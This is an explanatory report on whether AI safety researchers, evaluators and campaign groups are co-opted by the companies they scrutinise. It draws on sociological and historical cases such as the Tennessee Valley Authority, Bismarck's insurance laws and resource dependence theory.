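# Co-optation of safety and advocacy organisations by the industries they oversee

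## What co-optation means and how to recognise it

Social scientists use the word co-optation for what happens when an institution takes its critics in, or gives them a stake in it, and their challenge to it weakens as a result. A critic who takes a company's money but goes on fighting it exactly as before has not been co-opted. Companies that build advanced AI systems employ, help to fund or give access to many of the people whose work is to find fault with those systems, including safety researchers on staff and outside testers of unreleased models. The companies also make public promises in response to criticism. These gains may make critics less willing to challenge the commercial arrangements they work within.

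In this report, a safety team is a group of employees at an AI company whose job is to reduce the risks of its systems. An evaluator is an outside organisation, such as the Californian nonprofit METR, that tests AI models or reviews a company's safety practices. An embedded evaluator has staff with continuing access inside the company, close to that of an employee. Campaign groups, such as PauseAI, press legislators and the public for limits on the industry. Donors, such as the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), fund much of the testing and campaigning. A watchdog is any outside organisation that examines, criticises or campaigns about an industry. A concession is anything a company grants its critics, whether access, money, a policy or a promise. A voluntary commitment is a promise that no law enforces and that the company can withdraw.

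A company could take away a safety researcher's salary or an evaluator's access. It may have nothing to take away from a campaign group, but the group's donors could withdraw their funding.

### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

The modern use of the term "co-optation" goes back to Philip Selznick, an American sociologist who studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in the 1940s and wrote *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress had created the TVA in 1933 to dam the Tennessee River, control its floods, produce electricity and fertiliser, and help develop one of the poorest regions of the country. The TVA was a federal agency from outside the valley, and private power companies fought it in court. Its directors responded with a "grass roots" doctrine of running programmes through the valley's existing institutions wherever they could.

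The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) handed the running of its agricultural programme to the land-grant colleges and their close ally, the American Farm Bureau Federation, which spoke mainly for more prosperous farmers. The colleges were state institutions whose extension services sent advisers to the counties. These services distributed the TVA's fertiliser through demonstration farms, and TVA money helped pay their staff. People who shared the colleges' outlook also held positions inside the agency, including on its three-man board, where Harcourt Morgan, a former president of the University of Tennessee, oversaw agriculture.

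In return, the agency gained local allies, above all for the electricity programme. By Selznick's account, it made large concessions for their support. The TVA sided with the colleges and the Farm Bureau against other New Deal agencies, including the Farm Security Administration, which lent to poor and tenant farmers. It also dropped a policy of keeping a wide belt of land around its reservoirs in public ownership. Black farmers and the colleges that served them got little from the farm programme, which white institutions ran.

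Selznick drew a general process from this. *Philip Selznick* (Betz, 1964) quotes the book's description of co-optation as "the process of absorbing new elements" into an organisation's leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence". Selznick distinguished two kinds. In formal co-optation, an institution gives outsiders a visible seat and some of the administrative work and public responsibility, but keeps the decisions for itself, as the TVA did with the farmers' associations it set up around its programmes. In informal co-optation, an institution gives actual influence over policy to people who could seriously harm it, as the TVA did with the land-grant colleges and the Farm Bureau. Neither side advertises this influence, because admitting it openly would damage the institution's claim to serve everybody.

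An AI company that appoints a critic to an advisory council without a vote is practising formal co-optation. If it rewrites a policy because a critic could otherwise turn legislators against it, that is closer to informal co-optation, and the critic has won something. People now mostly use "co-opted" to accuse whoever joined the institution. In the Tennessee Valley, the institution that admitted outsiders also changed, by Selznick's account a great deal, so the existence of a tie alone doesn't show who influenced whom.

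Scholars have read the case differently. Betz saw it as a strong argument for such links, which could keep an agency stable and channel popular feeling into a region's democratic development. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's early history, attributes the agency's development to New Deal conflicts, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". According to *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), the lasting effect of Selznick's book was on method, because it led scholars to study organisations as sites of political struggle among interest groups. All of this work concerns one agency in one region, so it offers a mechanism for co-optation but no estimate of how often it operates.

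### Gamson's four outcomes

William Gamson, another American sociologist, studied co-optation from the challengers' side. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he drew a sample of 53 groups, including trade unions and reform societies, that had challenged a powerful opponent in the United States between 1800 and 1945. He and his coders applied a fixed set of questions to each group's historical record and classified how its challenge had ended on two yes-or-no measures, acceptance and new advantages, which gave four possible outcomes. Acceptance meant that the opponents had come to treat the group as a legitimate representative of its people, by consulting it, negotiating with it, recognising it formally or giving its members positions. New advantages meant that the people the group represented had gained some of what it was asking for.

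| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Full response (20 groups) | Co-optation (5 groups) |
| **Not accepted** | Preemption (6 groups) | Collapse (22 groups) |

In this scheme, co-optation means that a group's opponents recognise it but it gets no results. In preemption, the opponents give the group's people part of what they wanted without recognising the group, which loses much of its reason to exist. When companies face possible regulation, preemption means more specifically granting part of a demand so that a stronger binding rule is never adopted. Lawyers use the word differently, for a federal law that overrides state law. Some critics go further and argue that reforms in general stabilise the system they correct.

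Co-optation was the rarest outcome in Gamson's sample, which is a weak reason not to presume it. The sample includes only five cases of it and stops in 1945, long before anyone paid a nonprofit to test software. Gamson's categories are also hard to apply to the kind of concessions AI companies tend to make. Suppose a company invites a campaign group to regular meetings and publishes a safety policy that the group had asked for. The group has won a full response if the policy counts as a new advantage, but it looks co-opted if the company can drop the policy the next year and does. The categories cannot settle whether a revocable promise is an advantage, and much of the disagreement about AI depends on that question.

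His two questions also don't cover how the group behaved afterwards. A group that joins talks, gains nothing and goes on protesting as strongly as before falls into his co-optation cell. The definition at the start of this section would exclude it, because its challenge has not weakened.

Later work on social movements describes some of what happens to the co-opted group. Holdo and Bengtsson's *Non-Cooptation as Strategy* defines co-optation as absorbing contenders through practices that only look cooperative, so that they work with the co-opter but gain no new advantages. The contenders then stop looking credible and independent, lose their legitimacy and become politically irrelevant. This can also hurt the co-opter. If a company wants an evaluator's good opinion in order to reassure the public, that opinion stops being reassuring once the public sees the evaluator as dependent on the company.

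Holdo argues in *Power Games* that even if elites always act to maintain their power, co-optation may often be the wrong strategy for them because, unlike cooperation, it does not generate legitimacy. He divides dealings between elites and movements into three phases: preparation, setting terms, and confrontation. In each phase, the elites' choice depends on whether legitimacy looks useful for their goals. This argument is about what elites have reason to do, but a company could still benefit for years from a critic that only appeared independent, provided that few people looked closely.

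Co-optation also comes in degrees. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* describes the community mediation movement in the United States, which offered ways to settle disputes outside the formal legal system. Over a quarter of a century, the movement became increasingly institutionalised as its relationship with the courts developed. The study divides its co-optation into four stages, each with several steps. If other movements change in a similar way, there may be no single meeting or payment that marks the point of co-optation, and people who look for one will miss the gradual process.

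### What is easily mistaken for it

Regulatory capture occurs when a public regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The regulator can leave its legal powers unused or use them to benefit the industry. A watchdog has no such powers, only its findings, its reputation and its freedom to speak, so a company that wanted to tame it would have to target those.

Goal displacement is an organisation's drift from its purpose towards maintaining itself, and it can happen without any company's involvement. Robert Michels, on whose work Betz notes that Selznick drew, described it in the socialist parties of Europe before the First World War, where officials came to care more about the party's survival than about the change it existed to bring about. An evaluator might drift in the same way if it measured its success by the number of models it had tested. It would then value access for its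 own sake, which would make it easier for a company to co-opt it by offering access.

A company engages in ethics washing when it displays ethical concern instead of changing its conduct. It can do this with a document that its own staff wrote and no critic ever saw. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) compares the charge of ethics washing with the history of human rights after the Second World War. In both, it finds that ruling institutions appeal to moral ideals to support their claim to legitimacy, while the movements that hold those ideals depend on sponsor institutions to stay politically relevant. If a critic lends their name to such a display but remains just as critical, the company has engaged in ethics washing without co-opting the critic.

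Honest persuasion is the hardest thing to distinguish from co-optation. A researcher may go into a company expecting careless work, find careful work, and say so. From outside, this looks just like co-optation, because the researcher has the same tie to the company, changes tone in the same way and quite possibly publishes the same sentences. The difference is that evidence caused the change, and an organisation that could never change its mind in response to evidence would be useless as an evaluator.

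### A test, and an invented case

The test that separates co-optation from honest persuasion, and from drift that would have happened anyway, is whether the organisation would have said or done something different without its tie to the industry. The tie made the difference if, for example, the organisation would otherwise have published a harsher finding or backed a bill on which it stayed silent. If it would have said and done the same things, it was not co-opted, however comfortable the arrangement looks.

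No one can directly observe how an organisation would have acted without its ties to industry. Researchers can compare its statements before and after a tie began, compare how groups with and without ties judge the same product, or compare a draft with the published text, but each method leaves some other explanation open. For example, companies choose which groups they form ties with, and they may choose watchdogs that were already mild, so the two kinds of group could have differed before any tie existed. Silence is even harder to study, because a report that nobody wrote leaves no draft to examine.

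The test also examines organisations one at a time, so it misses funding selection, which is visible only across the whole field. If donors prefer cooperative groups, those groups grow while hostile ones stay small. The field's overall views then shift even though no group has changed its own.

Suppose a company gives an evaluator six weeks with an unreleased model, on terms that let the company read the report before publication. The draft states that testers got past the model's safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts, and it recommends delaying the release. The published report gives 12 in 100 and recommends "further monitoring". Somebody leaks the draft, and critics point out that the evaluator hopes for a contract on the company's next model.

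Suppose the company's engineers had shown that a configuration error switched off a safeguard in 18 of the attempts, and that the evaluator repeated those attempts with the safeguard on and failed every time. The evaluator would then have been honestly persuaded to change its figure from 30 to 12, and would have done so even with no hope of further work. But if its own written standard calls for delay whenever testers succeed in more than 10 attempts out of 100, it should still have recommended delay. Unless it can give another reason for departing from its standard, the hope of another contract becomes the more likely explanation, and the recommendation may be co-opted even though the correction was honest.

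Here, "without the tie" is more useful if it means that the evaluator still has its six weeks of access but no interest in being asked back. With no access, there would have been no tests and no report, so almost any softened report would look like a gain by comparison. An outsider who has only the published text has little hope of working out what the evaluator would have written without that interest. Someone could come fairly close if they also had the draft, the records of the repeated attempts, and the evaluator's report on a model from a rival company that it expected no further work from.

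## The view that reforms stabilise the system they correct

A reform can do everything its supporters hoped for and still leave them further from their larger aim. For example, a law might shorten the working day, and the workers who benefit might then stop asking who should own the factory. Critics who make this argument usually describe four steps. First, the people who run the system grant the demands that are easiest to accept. Second, these concessions divide the challengers by satisfying only some of them, and make the system look fairer to everyone else. Third, the concessions create boards, inspectorates and salaried posts, whose holders come to depend on the arrangement they oversee. Fourth, the challenge to the system's core weakens as a result.

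These critics use "the core" to mean whatever the people in charge would give up last. The socialists who first made the argument meant private ownership of industry, and most of those who apply it to AI mean the companies' freedom to decide what they build and when they release it.

The argument can hold even if no one has been co-opted. A watchdog with ties to a company could say exactly what it would have said without them, win the outside testing it asked for, and still leave the public less worried about who controls the technology. The view is hard to check because the effects fall on people who may never have dealt with the company.

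### Luxemburg against Bernstein

The classic version came out of a quarrel in the German Social Democratic Party in the late 1890s. The party had a Marxist programme that anticipated the end of capitalism, but its daily work was elections, trade unions and campaigns for better laws. In *Evolutionary Socialism* (1899), Eduard Bernstein argued that this daily work was what mattered. He thought capitalism was not about to collapse, because the number of property owners was growing and the middle classes were changing without disappearing. He also thought factory laws, legal trade unions and democratic local government were already reducing the privileges of employers. He expected steady advance to bring more lasting success than a collapse would.

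In *Reform or Revolution* (1899), Rosa Luxemburg argued that Eduard Bernstein had turned reform from the German Social Democratic Party's means into its end. She supported the struggle for reforms, which she called the party's only way of engaging in class war, but objected to treating a series of reforms as a slower road to socialism. She wrote that people who chose legislation over taking political power were choosing "a different goal", a capitalism with fewer abuses.

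One of Luxemburg's two main reasons concerned who makes the laws. Bernstein's ally Konrad Schmidt described labour legislation as "social control" that would gradually reduce a factory's owner to its administrator. Luxemburg answered that even the best labour laws were no more socialist than a town's rules on street lamps, because the state represented the owners and so its labour laws regulated exploitation and protected ownership.

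Her other reason was that a parliament could not abolish wage labour by repealing a law, because no law obliges workers to take factory jobs. They take them because they are poor and own nothing to produce with. Serfdom, by contrast, consisted largely of legal duties, such as forced labour and payments on inheritance, which lords could give up one at a time.

Luxemburg's second reason proves less than she wanted. She held that no law could give workers the means of production while capitalism lasted, but Britain's parliament nationalised coal mines and railways by ordinary statute in the 1940s. A defender of Luxemburg can answer that the miners still worked for wages under managers, and that the owners were compensated. The case therefore shows that legislation can change who owns an industry, but not that it can achieve everything she cared about.

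Bernstein objected that anyone who expects socialism to come only through a catastrophe ought to oppose the reforms that make a catastrophe less likely. Luxemburg disagreed because she thought some gains strengthened the people who won them. In her view, voting rights and self-government gave workers tools to use later, and the struggle for them taught workers what their interests were. She therefore held that reforms stabilise capitalism when a movement gives up its larger aim for them, which is a narrower claim than the slogan people often take from her. But she also granted that, on a first comparison, the two kinds of party practice looked the same and differed only in the "how". An observer who saw only the campaigns and the laws could not easily have told which kind of party was at work.

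### How concessions divide challengers

Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist leader, tried to explain how a ruling group could carry out large changes and stay in charge, a process he called "passive revolution". He wrote about it in the notebooks he kept while imprisoned by the Fascists, which account for much of his later reputation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci*. His main example was the unification of Italy in the nineteenth century, so the English edition, *Selections from the Prison Notebooks*, places the note on the concept among those on Italian history.

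Two groups led the struggle to unify Italy. The Moderates, around the Piedmontese statesman Cavour, wanted a united monarchy that left property intact. The Action Party of Mazzini and Garibaldi had more radical and popular supporters. Italy was united on the Moderates' terms, and most peasants who had hoped for land did not get it. Over the following decades, governing politicians drew opposition leaders into their majorities, first one by one and later in whole groups, a practice Italians called *trasformismo*. This left the opposition's followers without the people who could have organised them, though their grievances remained.

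This mechanism is more exact than a general loss of nerve. It separates leaders from followers, and it can work even when the leaders obtain part of their programme. It has limits as evidence, though. *Gramsci's Revolutions* notes that Gramsci only sketched the idea, tentatively, in 27 notes over more than four years, and later writers have had considerable freedom to decide what counts as a case. Some readers also think Gramsci believed that a class that comes to power this way never wins much real consent, and so rules over a weak democracy. If so, absorbing the opposition helped Italy's rulers stay in power for longer but somewhat reduced their legitimacy, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that concessions make a system more legitimate.

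Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello offered a better account of legitimacy in *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (1999), which compared French management handbooks from the 1960s and the 1990s. They argued that capitalism cannot supply its own moral reasons for people to work hard, so its managers borrow reasons from its critics. They distinguished a "social critique", which attacks poverty and exploitation, from an "artistic critique", which attacks boredom, hierarchy and the loss of freedom at work. French employers faced both after the strikes of May 1968. They answered the social critique first, with wage agreements and stronger job protection. When this proved expensive and failed to restore order in the workplace, they answered the artistic critique by offering autonomy, teamwork and projects in place of close supervision.

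The newer handbooks praised flexible, creative workers in language close to that of the protesters. Employers also used flexibility to introduce insecure contracts, which weakened the unions that advanced the social critique. A real victory for one group of critics thus helped to undo the other group's gains, without any need for bribery.

Boltanski and Chiapello argued that criticism can also force employers to make improvements they would not otherwise have made, and that new forms of criticism appear once people see how the new arrangement harms them. However, they relied on handbooks, which record how managers justified work and are weaker evidence of how firms ran it. Economic pressures such as foreign competition could have produced flexible contracts in France even without the students' complaints.

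### Officials with something to lose

The German sociologist Robert Michels described goal displacement in Europe's socialist parties and attributed it to officials who acquire reasons to protect their movement from risk. He was an active member of the German Social Democrats from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). His book *Political Parties* (1911) drew heavily on what he saw there.

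Thousands of members cannot meet to settle daily business, so they delegate it. Michels recalled in *Oligarchy* that in the party's early days, a local representative kept his ordinary job and received little or no pay. As the work grew more technical, the party needed full-time officials who understood law, accounts and negotiation. These officials came to know things the members did not. They stayed in post for years, and their salaries gave them a way of life they would lose if the members removed them or the state crushed the party.

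Michels's figures on the party's training school in Berlin show how strong that attraction could be. Of 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement and 49 found jobs in it immediately afterwards. The other 40 went back to manual labour, and Michels thought people in their position tended to resent the party for it. He also wrote that the party's leaders at first distrusted a movement of young socialists. When they found they could not suppress it, they set up a central committee to guide it, with four seats each for the party, the trade unions and the young socialists.

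Michels concluded that every organisation becomes an oligarchy, and that growth makes even revolutionary parties conservative. This is plausible as a tendency, and Jacobin accepts that much while rejecting the larger theory. But the American printers' union is a well-known exception to the iron law. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes how two organised parties in the union had competed for office for decades and regularly replaced each other.

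If organisation itself produces cautious officials, as his theory holds, then even a group that refuses all concessions from its opponents will have them once it is large enough to need staff.

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward drew a practical conclusion from similar premises in *Poor People's Movements* (1977). They examined the movements of the unemployed and of industrial workers in the 1930s, the civil rights movement, and the welfare rights movement of the 1960s, in which they had taken part. Poor people have little money and few votes to trade, so Piven and Cloward argue that their power lies in disruption, such as strikes, riots, sit-ins and refusals to pay rent. Officials respond with concessions, and they also offer the movement's leaders meetings, grants and recognition. The leaders take these as a sign that a permanent membership organisation can deliver more, so they turn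 to recruiting and lobbying, which officials tolerate much more readily. Once the unrest fades, officials no longer need the organisation, and it either shrinks or survives because it has become harmless.

William Gamson, whose study of 53 challenging groups had found that bureaucratic ones tended to do better, replied with Emilie Schmeidler in *Organizing the Poor* (1984). They objected that Piven and Cloward had set organisation and disruption too firmly against each other. Research by the sociologist Aldon Morris supports this objection. It showed that the civil rights sit-ins of 1960 spread quickly across the South through Black churches, colleges and existing civil rights groups, which supplied meeting places, training and money. Piven and Cloward answered that their quarrel was with mass-membership organisations, and that they had never opposed organisers who plan disruption. This clarification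 is reasonable, but it gives up much of their general claim against organisation. An organisation's ability to support disruption then depends on what it needs to survive. A church that lives on its members' donations can support an illegal protest at less risk to itself than a group whose budget comes from city hall.

### Bismarck's insurance

Otto von Bismarck's government was unusually open about using reform to pacify its critics. In 1878 he obtained a law that banned the Social Democrats' organisations, meetings and newspapers, though their candidates could still stand for the Reichstag, the national parliament. He then proposed compulsory insurance for workers against sickness, accidents and old age. In a message to the Reichstag in November 1881, the emperor presented welfare as a complement to repression, and Bismarck said in private that a man who could expect a pension was more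 contented and easier to manage.

If the plan had worked as he intended, support for the Social Democrats should have fallen, or at least stopped growing, as the insurance took effect.

| Reichstag election | Social Democrats' share of the vote | State of the insurance laws |
|---|---|---|
| 1881 | 6.1% | None passed |
| 1884 | 9.7% | Sickness and accident laws passed, neither yet in force |
| 1887 | 10.1% | Sickness and accident insurance in force |
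| 1890 | 19.7% | Pension law also passed, first payments due in 1891 |

Their share more than tripled in nine years, and nearly doubled between the two elections at which workers already had sickness and accident cover. These figures are strong evidence that insurance did not break the party. They don't rule out an effect, because the industrial workforce was growing at the same time, and the ban may have driven workers towards the party even as it made campaigning harder. Perhaps the share would have reached 25% without the insurance. By 1890 no one had drawn a pension under the new law, so pensions had had little chance to affect the vote.

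The concessions may even have encouraged further demands. Alexis de Tocqueville argued in 1856, writing about France before its revolution, that people patiently endure a hardship while it seems inevitable but find it intolerable once they see that it can be removed. Bismarck also gave workers a good reason to vote for the Social Democrats again when he told the Reichstag in 1884 that even the modest social reforms made so far would not exist without the party and the fear it inspired.

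Defenders of the stabilising view also reply that insurance helped turn the party those voters supported, the Social Democrats, from a revolutionary party into a cautious one with offices, jobs and legal standing to protect. Workers paid two thirds of the contributions to the local sickness funds and elected two thirds of the members of the funds' governing bodies. The Social Democrats had voted against the insurance laws, but in the 1890s their members began to win these elections, and many found paid work in the funds. The party kept growing and won more than a third of the vote in 1912. In August 1914 its deputies voted to finance the war.

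The posts existed, as Michels would have predicted, but the 1914 vote for war credits is poor evidence of their influence. The German deputies feared a Russian invasion and a new ban on the party, and French socialists, whose country had no compulsory sickness insurance, also voted for war credits. The funds may have made some officials more careful, but they are less likely to explain the party's conduct on the eve of a European war.

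### The National Civic Federation

An authoritarian government designed the German reforms. In the United States, the National Civic Federation, founded in 1900, brought employers and union leaders together to design reforms. Its early leaders included Mark Hanna, an industrialist and Republican senator, and Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor. A third group, which included bankers and university presidents, represented "the public". The federation mediated in strikes, encouraged agreements between firms and unions, and drafted model laws.

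Two American historians made the Progressive Era a leading case of reform from above. In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), Gabriel Kolko argued that large firms wanted much of the federal regulation passed between 1900 and 1916. Mergers had failed to end competition, he wrote, and national rules offered stability and protection from harsher state laws. Large meatpackers, for instance, stood to gain from federal inspection because it reassured foreign buyers. James Weinstein's *The Corporate Ideal in the Liberal State* (1968) centres on the National Civic Federation. He argued that its business members saw some concessions to moderate unions as a way to keep workers away from the socialists, who were then winning local elections in many American towns.

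Workers' compensation was his best example. Before it, injured workers had to sue their employer and prove negligence. Many received nothing, but juries were growing more generous and lawmakers were removing some of the employers' defences. The federation promoted compensation laws under which every injured worker received a fixed payment and usually gave up the right to sue. This made employers' costs predictable, and courts no longer considered who controlled dangerous workplaces.

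Several historians have disputed the general picture. Robert Wiebe's *Businessmen and Reform* (1962) had already shown that businessmen were divided by region, size and trade, so most regulation had both supporters and opponents among them. The National Association of Manufacturers fought the federation's friendly policy towards unions. Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that federal regulators refused the railways the higher rates they needed and so deprived them of investment. If he was right, regulation badly hurt an industry that Kolko had treated as its beneficiary.

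The economists Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor concluded in *A Prelude to the Welfare State* (2000) that workers' compensation laws passed because employers, workers and insurers all expected to gain. Injured workers and their families received more on average than they had under the old system, although Fishback and Kantor also found that non-union workers' wages fell, offsetting much of the cost. Business support for a reform is therefore weak evidence that the other side got a bad deal. Weinstein also needed to show that workers would otherwise have won something better, which is much harder to establish.

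In 1911 the convention of the United Mine Workers told John Mitchell, the union's former president, to choose between the union and his paid post at the National Civic Federation. He left the federation. Rightly or wrongly, the miners believed he had been co-opted, and they could use their vote to act on that belief.

### From ethics principles to safe products

Ben Green's *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) applied this tradition to the digital industry. After the scandals of the late 2010s over disinformation, biased algorithms and military contracts, technology companies published ethical principles and appointed advisory boards. Of the 36 prominent statements of AI principles in one set Green cites, 2 dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. The boards had no authority to stop a project. According to an ethnographic study of Silicon Valley he relies on, ethics staff looked for practices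 "which the organization is not yet doing but is capable of doing". Green calls these relatively costless reforms, and they closely fit the argument's opening premise.

He explains the rest through what sociologists of social movements call corporatisation, in which companies take up a movement's ideas and end up shaping them. A movement is vulnerable if some of its factions are willing to work with companies, because only those factions receive money, or if its complaints suggest a technical fix. For example, a company can sell or publish a tool that measures bias in an algorithm used by a criminal court, while the question of whether courts should use such algorithms gets less attention.

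One of Green's cases is a group of experts that advised the European Commission on AI. Thomas Metzinger, one of only four ethicists among its 52 members, had the task of drawing up "red lines" for uses of AI that should never happen. By his account, industry representatives had them removed from the group's guidelines, published in 2019. This appears to support the stabilising view, but the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, prohibits several uses of AI outright, including the scoring of citizens' behaviour that Metzinger had wanted to rule out. The Act does not cover military systems, so it does not ban the autonomous weapons on his list. The weak guidelines did not prevent binding rules, although they may have shaped or delayed them.

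Some researchers also reject the description of their field. When Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 2019 that the discourse of "ethical AI" served a corporate effort to avoid enforceable restrictions, others replied that this account left out the scholars and activists who used ethics to expose harm. Green reports that three prominent critics of the industry sided with Ochigame. One said that AI ethics was not a movement, and another that many of those scholars and activists did not frame their work as "ethical AI". The dispute was partly about whom the label covered. If "tech ethics" means only what companies sponsor, the claim that companies have co-opted it is nearly true by definition.

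Brian Chen (2023), policy director of the research institute Data & Society, made a similar argument about the word "safety" in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*. The piece was written two weeks after President Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Politicians had used one label for both critics who feared that advanced AI could destroy humanity and critics concerned with surveillance, discrimination and the treatment of workers. Chen feared that people who objected to the way AI companies extract data and labour would be left with only audits, standards and risk assessments as tools.

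He took the parallel from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration framed protection of Black Americans from white mobs as a right to safety from "lawless violence". On Murakawa's account, this framing made lawful violence more legitimate, made better-run police forces the goal, and later helped the prison system grow. Reformers could then contest whether a procedure was fair, but could hardly contest the punishment itself.

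In Gramsci's account, Italian rulers weakened an opposition by splitting it, whereas in Chen's, politicians weaken one by merging it into a coalition whose members can agree only on technical measures. Both could happen, but a theory that predicts the same result from division and from unity should specify when to expect each. Later events also count against part of Chen's forecast. President Trump began to dismantle the safety bureaucracy by revoking Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so it had not become very entrenched, and AI companies went on attracting investment without it.

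A third version concerns the research itself. An AI model that insults customers or ignores instructions is hard to sell, so work that makes models better behaved is also product development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example. People compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom were worried about the long-term dangers of AI, published an influential version in 2017. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. It released ChatGPT, which used the same method, at the end of that year.

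Critics add that a respected safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers and argue to legislators that it can regulate itself. On this view, safety researchers strengthen the business even when they are sincere and their methods work.

This research has well-established commercial value, but it may still have been worth doing, just as better brakes both help to sell cars and prevent deaths. Christiano made roughly this defence of his work in 2023. He accepted that it had probably hastened commercial products somewhat, but thought that developers would soon have found the method anyway, and that researchers needed to get past simple failures to study harder ones. The critics have a stronger case about which research gets done. A company recovers the cost of a study that makes its model more helpful, but loses money if a study concludes that the model should stay unreleased. *Safetywashing*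 (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with models' general ability, so a company could report progress on safety merely by building a more capable model. Other benchmarks in the paper did not show this pattern, so a funder who wanted research with less commercial appeal could find some.

### Reforms that shift power

Defenders of the stabilising view can explain almost any outcome. If the Social Democrats had lost votes after Germany introduced health insurance in 1883, defenders could have said that insurance had pacified the workers. The party gained votes, so they can say that insurance tamed the party instead. They can likewise say that a company that refuses an evaluator access is protecting its freedom to act, and that one that grants access is buying legitimacy. Because the view fits either decision, it doesn't help a watchdog decide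 what to accept.

Its supporters can repair this by stating in advance what the core arrangement is, how they will measure the challenge to it, and what they expect to happen after a concession. Suppose the core is an AI company's sole right to decide whether to release a model, and ten campaign groups are demanding a law to take that right away. The company then agrees to outside testing. If the stabilising view is right, fewer of the ten should still be pressing for the law two years later than in a comparable country where companies conceded nothing. If all ten are still pressing for it and are using the test results to support their case, the prediction has failed. Researchers can also measure whether public support for binding rules falls after a company makes a promise.

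André Gorz, an Austrian-born French philosopher, accepted that many reforms strengthen the system and asked which ones do not. In *Strategy for Labor*, published in French in 1964, he called a reform "reformist" if its supporters asked only for what the existing system could easily provide. A "non-reformist reform" starts from what people need and changes who has the power to decide, so that those who win it are better placed to win the next one. The same demand can be either, depending on how it is met. A housing programme that pays private developers to build on land they own leaves the same people making decisions about housing. If public bodies take over the land and tenants help run the estates, they gain some of that decision-making power.

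Gorz expected owners to resist such gains and absorb whatever they could not reverse, so a movement would have to keep using its new powers or lose them. This makes his distinction hard to apply when a law passes, because nobody can yet be sure whether its beneficiaries will use it. But outsiders can still examine which decisions the reform moves, and to whom, as the distinction suggests they should.

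By that standard, a safety policy that a company writes and can rewrite leaves every decision with the company. Outside testing gives people outside the company some knowledge, which critics can use if the evaluator is allowed to publish its findings. A public body with the legal power to block a release would take a decision away from the company, and Gorz would probably have counted it as a non-reformist reform. A body without computers or experts of its own would still have to judge each model on the evidence its developer chose to provide.

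## The view that dependence quiets watchdogs

A watchdog may grow quieter about a company simply because it needs something the company controls. People who hold this view would expect the same of a charity that relies on one city council, or of a local newspaper with one large advertiser. They make no claim about capitalism or how reforms affect it, but they do have to explain what the watchdog needs, who can withhold it, and how the need changes what the watchdog says.

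### Resource dependence

Resource dependence is reliance on another party for money, access or staff, which gives that party influence. The theory comes from Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), which describes an organisation's surroundings as a set of other organisations with their own interests. Any of these has power over the organisation if it controls something the organisation needs to survive.

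They took their idea of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who had argued in 1962 that power and dependence are the same thing seen from two ends. The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. B depends on A more if B badly wants what A controls, and less if B can get it elsewhere. As Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, sets out, A's advantage is the difference between the two dependences:

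advantage of A over B = (dependence of B on A) − (dependence of A on B)

A company that needs an evaluator's good opinion as much as the evaluator needs access has power over the evaluator but no advantage.

Pfeffer and Salancik named three things that make one organisation dependent on another: how important the resource is, how much discretion the other party has over who gets it, and how few alternatives there are. Importance has two parts, the resource's share of everything the organisation uses and whether the organisation could carry on without it. An evaluator might get its whole budget from foundations and test unreleased models from three companies. It would depend on those companies even though its accounts didn't show it, because it cannot do its work without access, each company can refuse, and nobody else can offer the same model. A law requiring developers to admit qualified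 evaluators would remove the companies' discretion but leave access just as important. Electricity works much like this, since every organisation needs it but the supplier cannot simply refuse to sell.

Emerson also wrote that the weaker party can want the resource less, find another source, make the stronger party want something in return, or join with others so that the stronger party has no alternative. Evaluators could join together by agreeing not to test a model without the right to publish. A weaker party can also remain dependent but avoid doing what the stronger party wants. *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing* lists methods for this, including secrecy and using one provider's demands to escape another's. For instance, an evaluator might tell a company that the evaluator's donors insist on publication.

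People who do none of this may adjust what they value so that giving way hurts less, which Emerson called cost reduction. Staff who have agreed not to publish a finding may come to believe that publishing it would have done little good. The company still has the same power over them, but they no longer feel it. They would truthfully tell an interviewer that they had changed their minds, so their sincerity is poor evidence that they were persuaded on the merits.

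Pfeffer and Salancik also expected dependence to change who has influence inside an organisation. The people who best manage its most pressing dependence gain power, which at an evaluator could mean whoever gets on well with the companies. But they stressed that organisations depend on several parties who want different things. If a watchdog publishes only mild reports, donors who pay for tough testing may stop paying, and legislators may stop listening. Dependence on a company puts a watchdog under pressure, but its dependence on others may push it the opposite way.

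The theory has a mixed research record. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, analysed 1,772 articles in 29 leading journals that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's 1978 book. Of these, 1,442 cited it without engaging with its argument, and only 88 tested it. The tests broadly supported its predictions about how organisations manage dependence, for example through mergers and alliances. The results on boards were less clear. Drawing on Selznick's account of co-optation, Pfeffer and Salancik had predicted that a firm would offer a board seat to another firm that constrained it, but studies disagreed about which firms seek such links. Most of this research concerns businesses, so it tells us little about whether a critic will hold back a finding. Studies of nonprofits that take industry money are a more direct test.

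### Cultural capture

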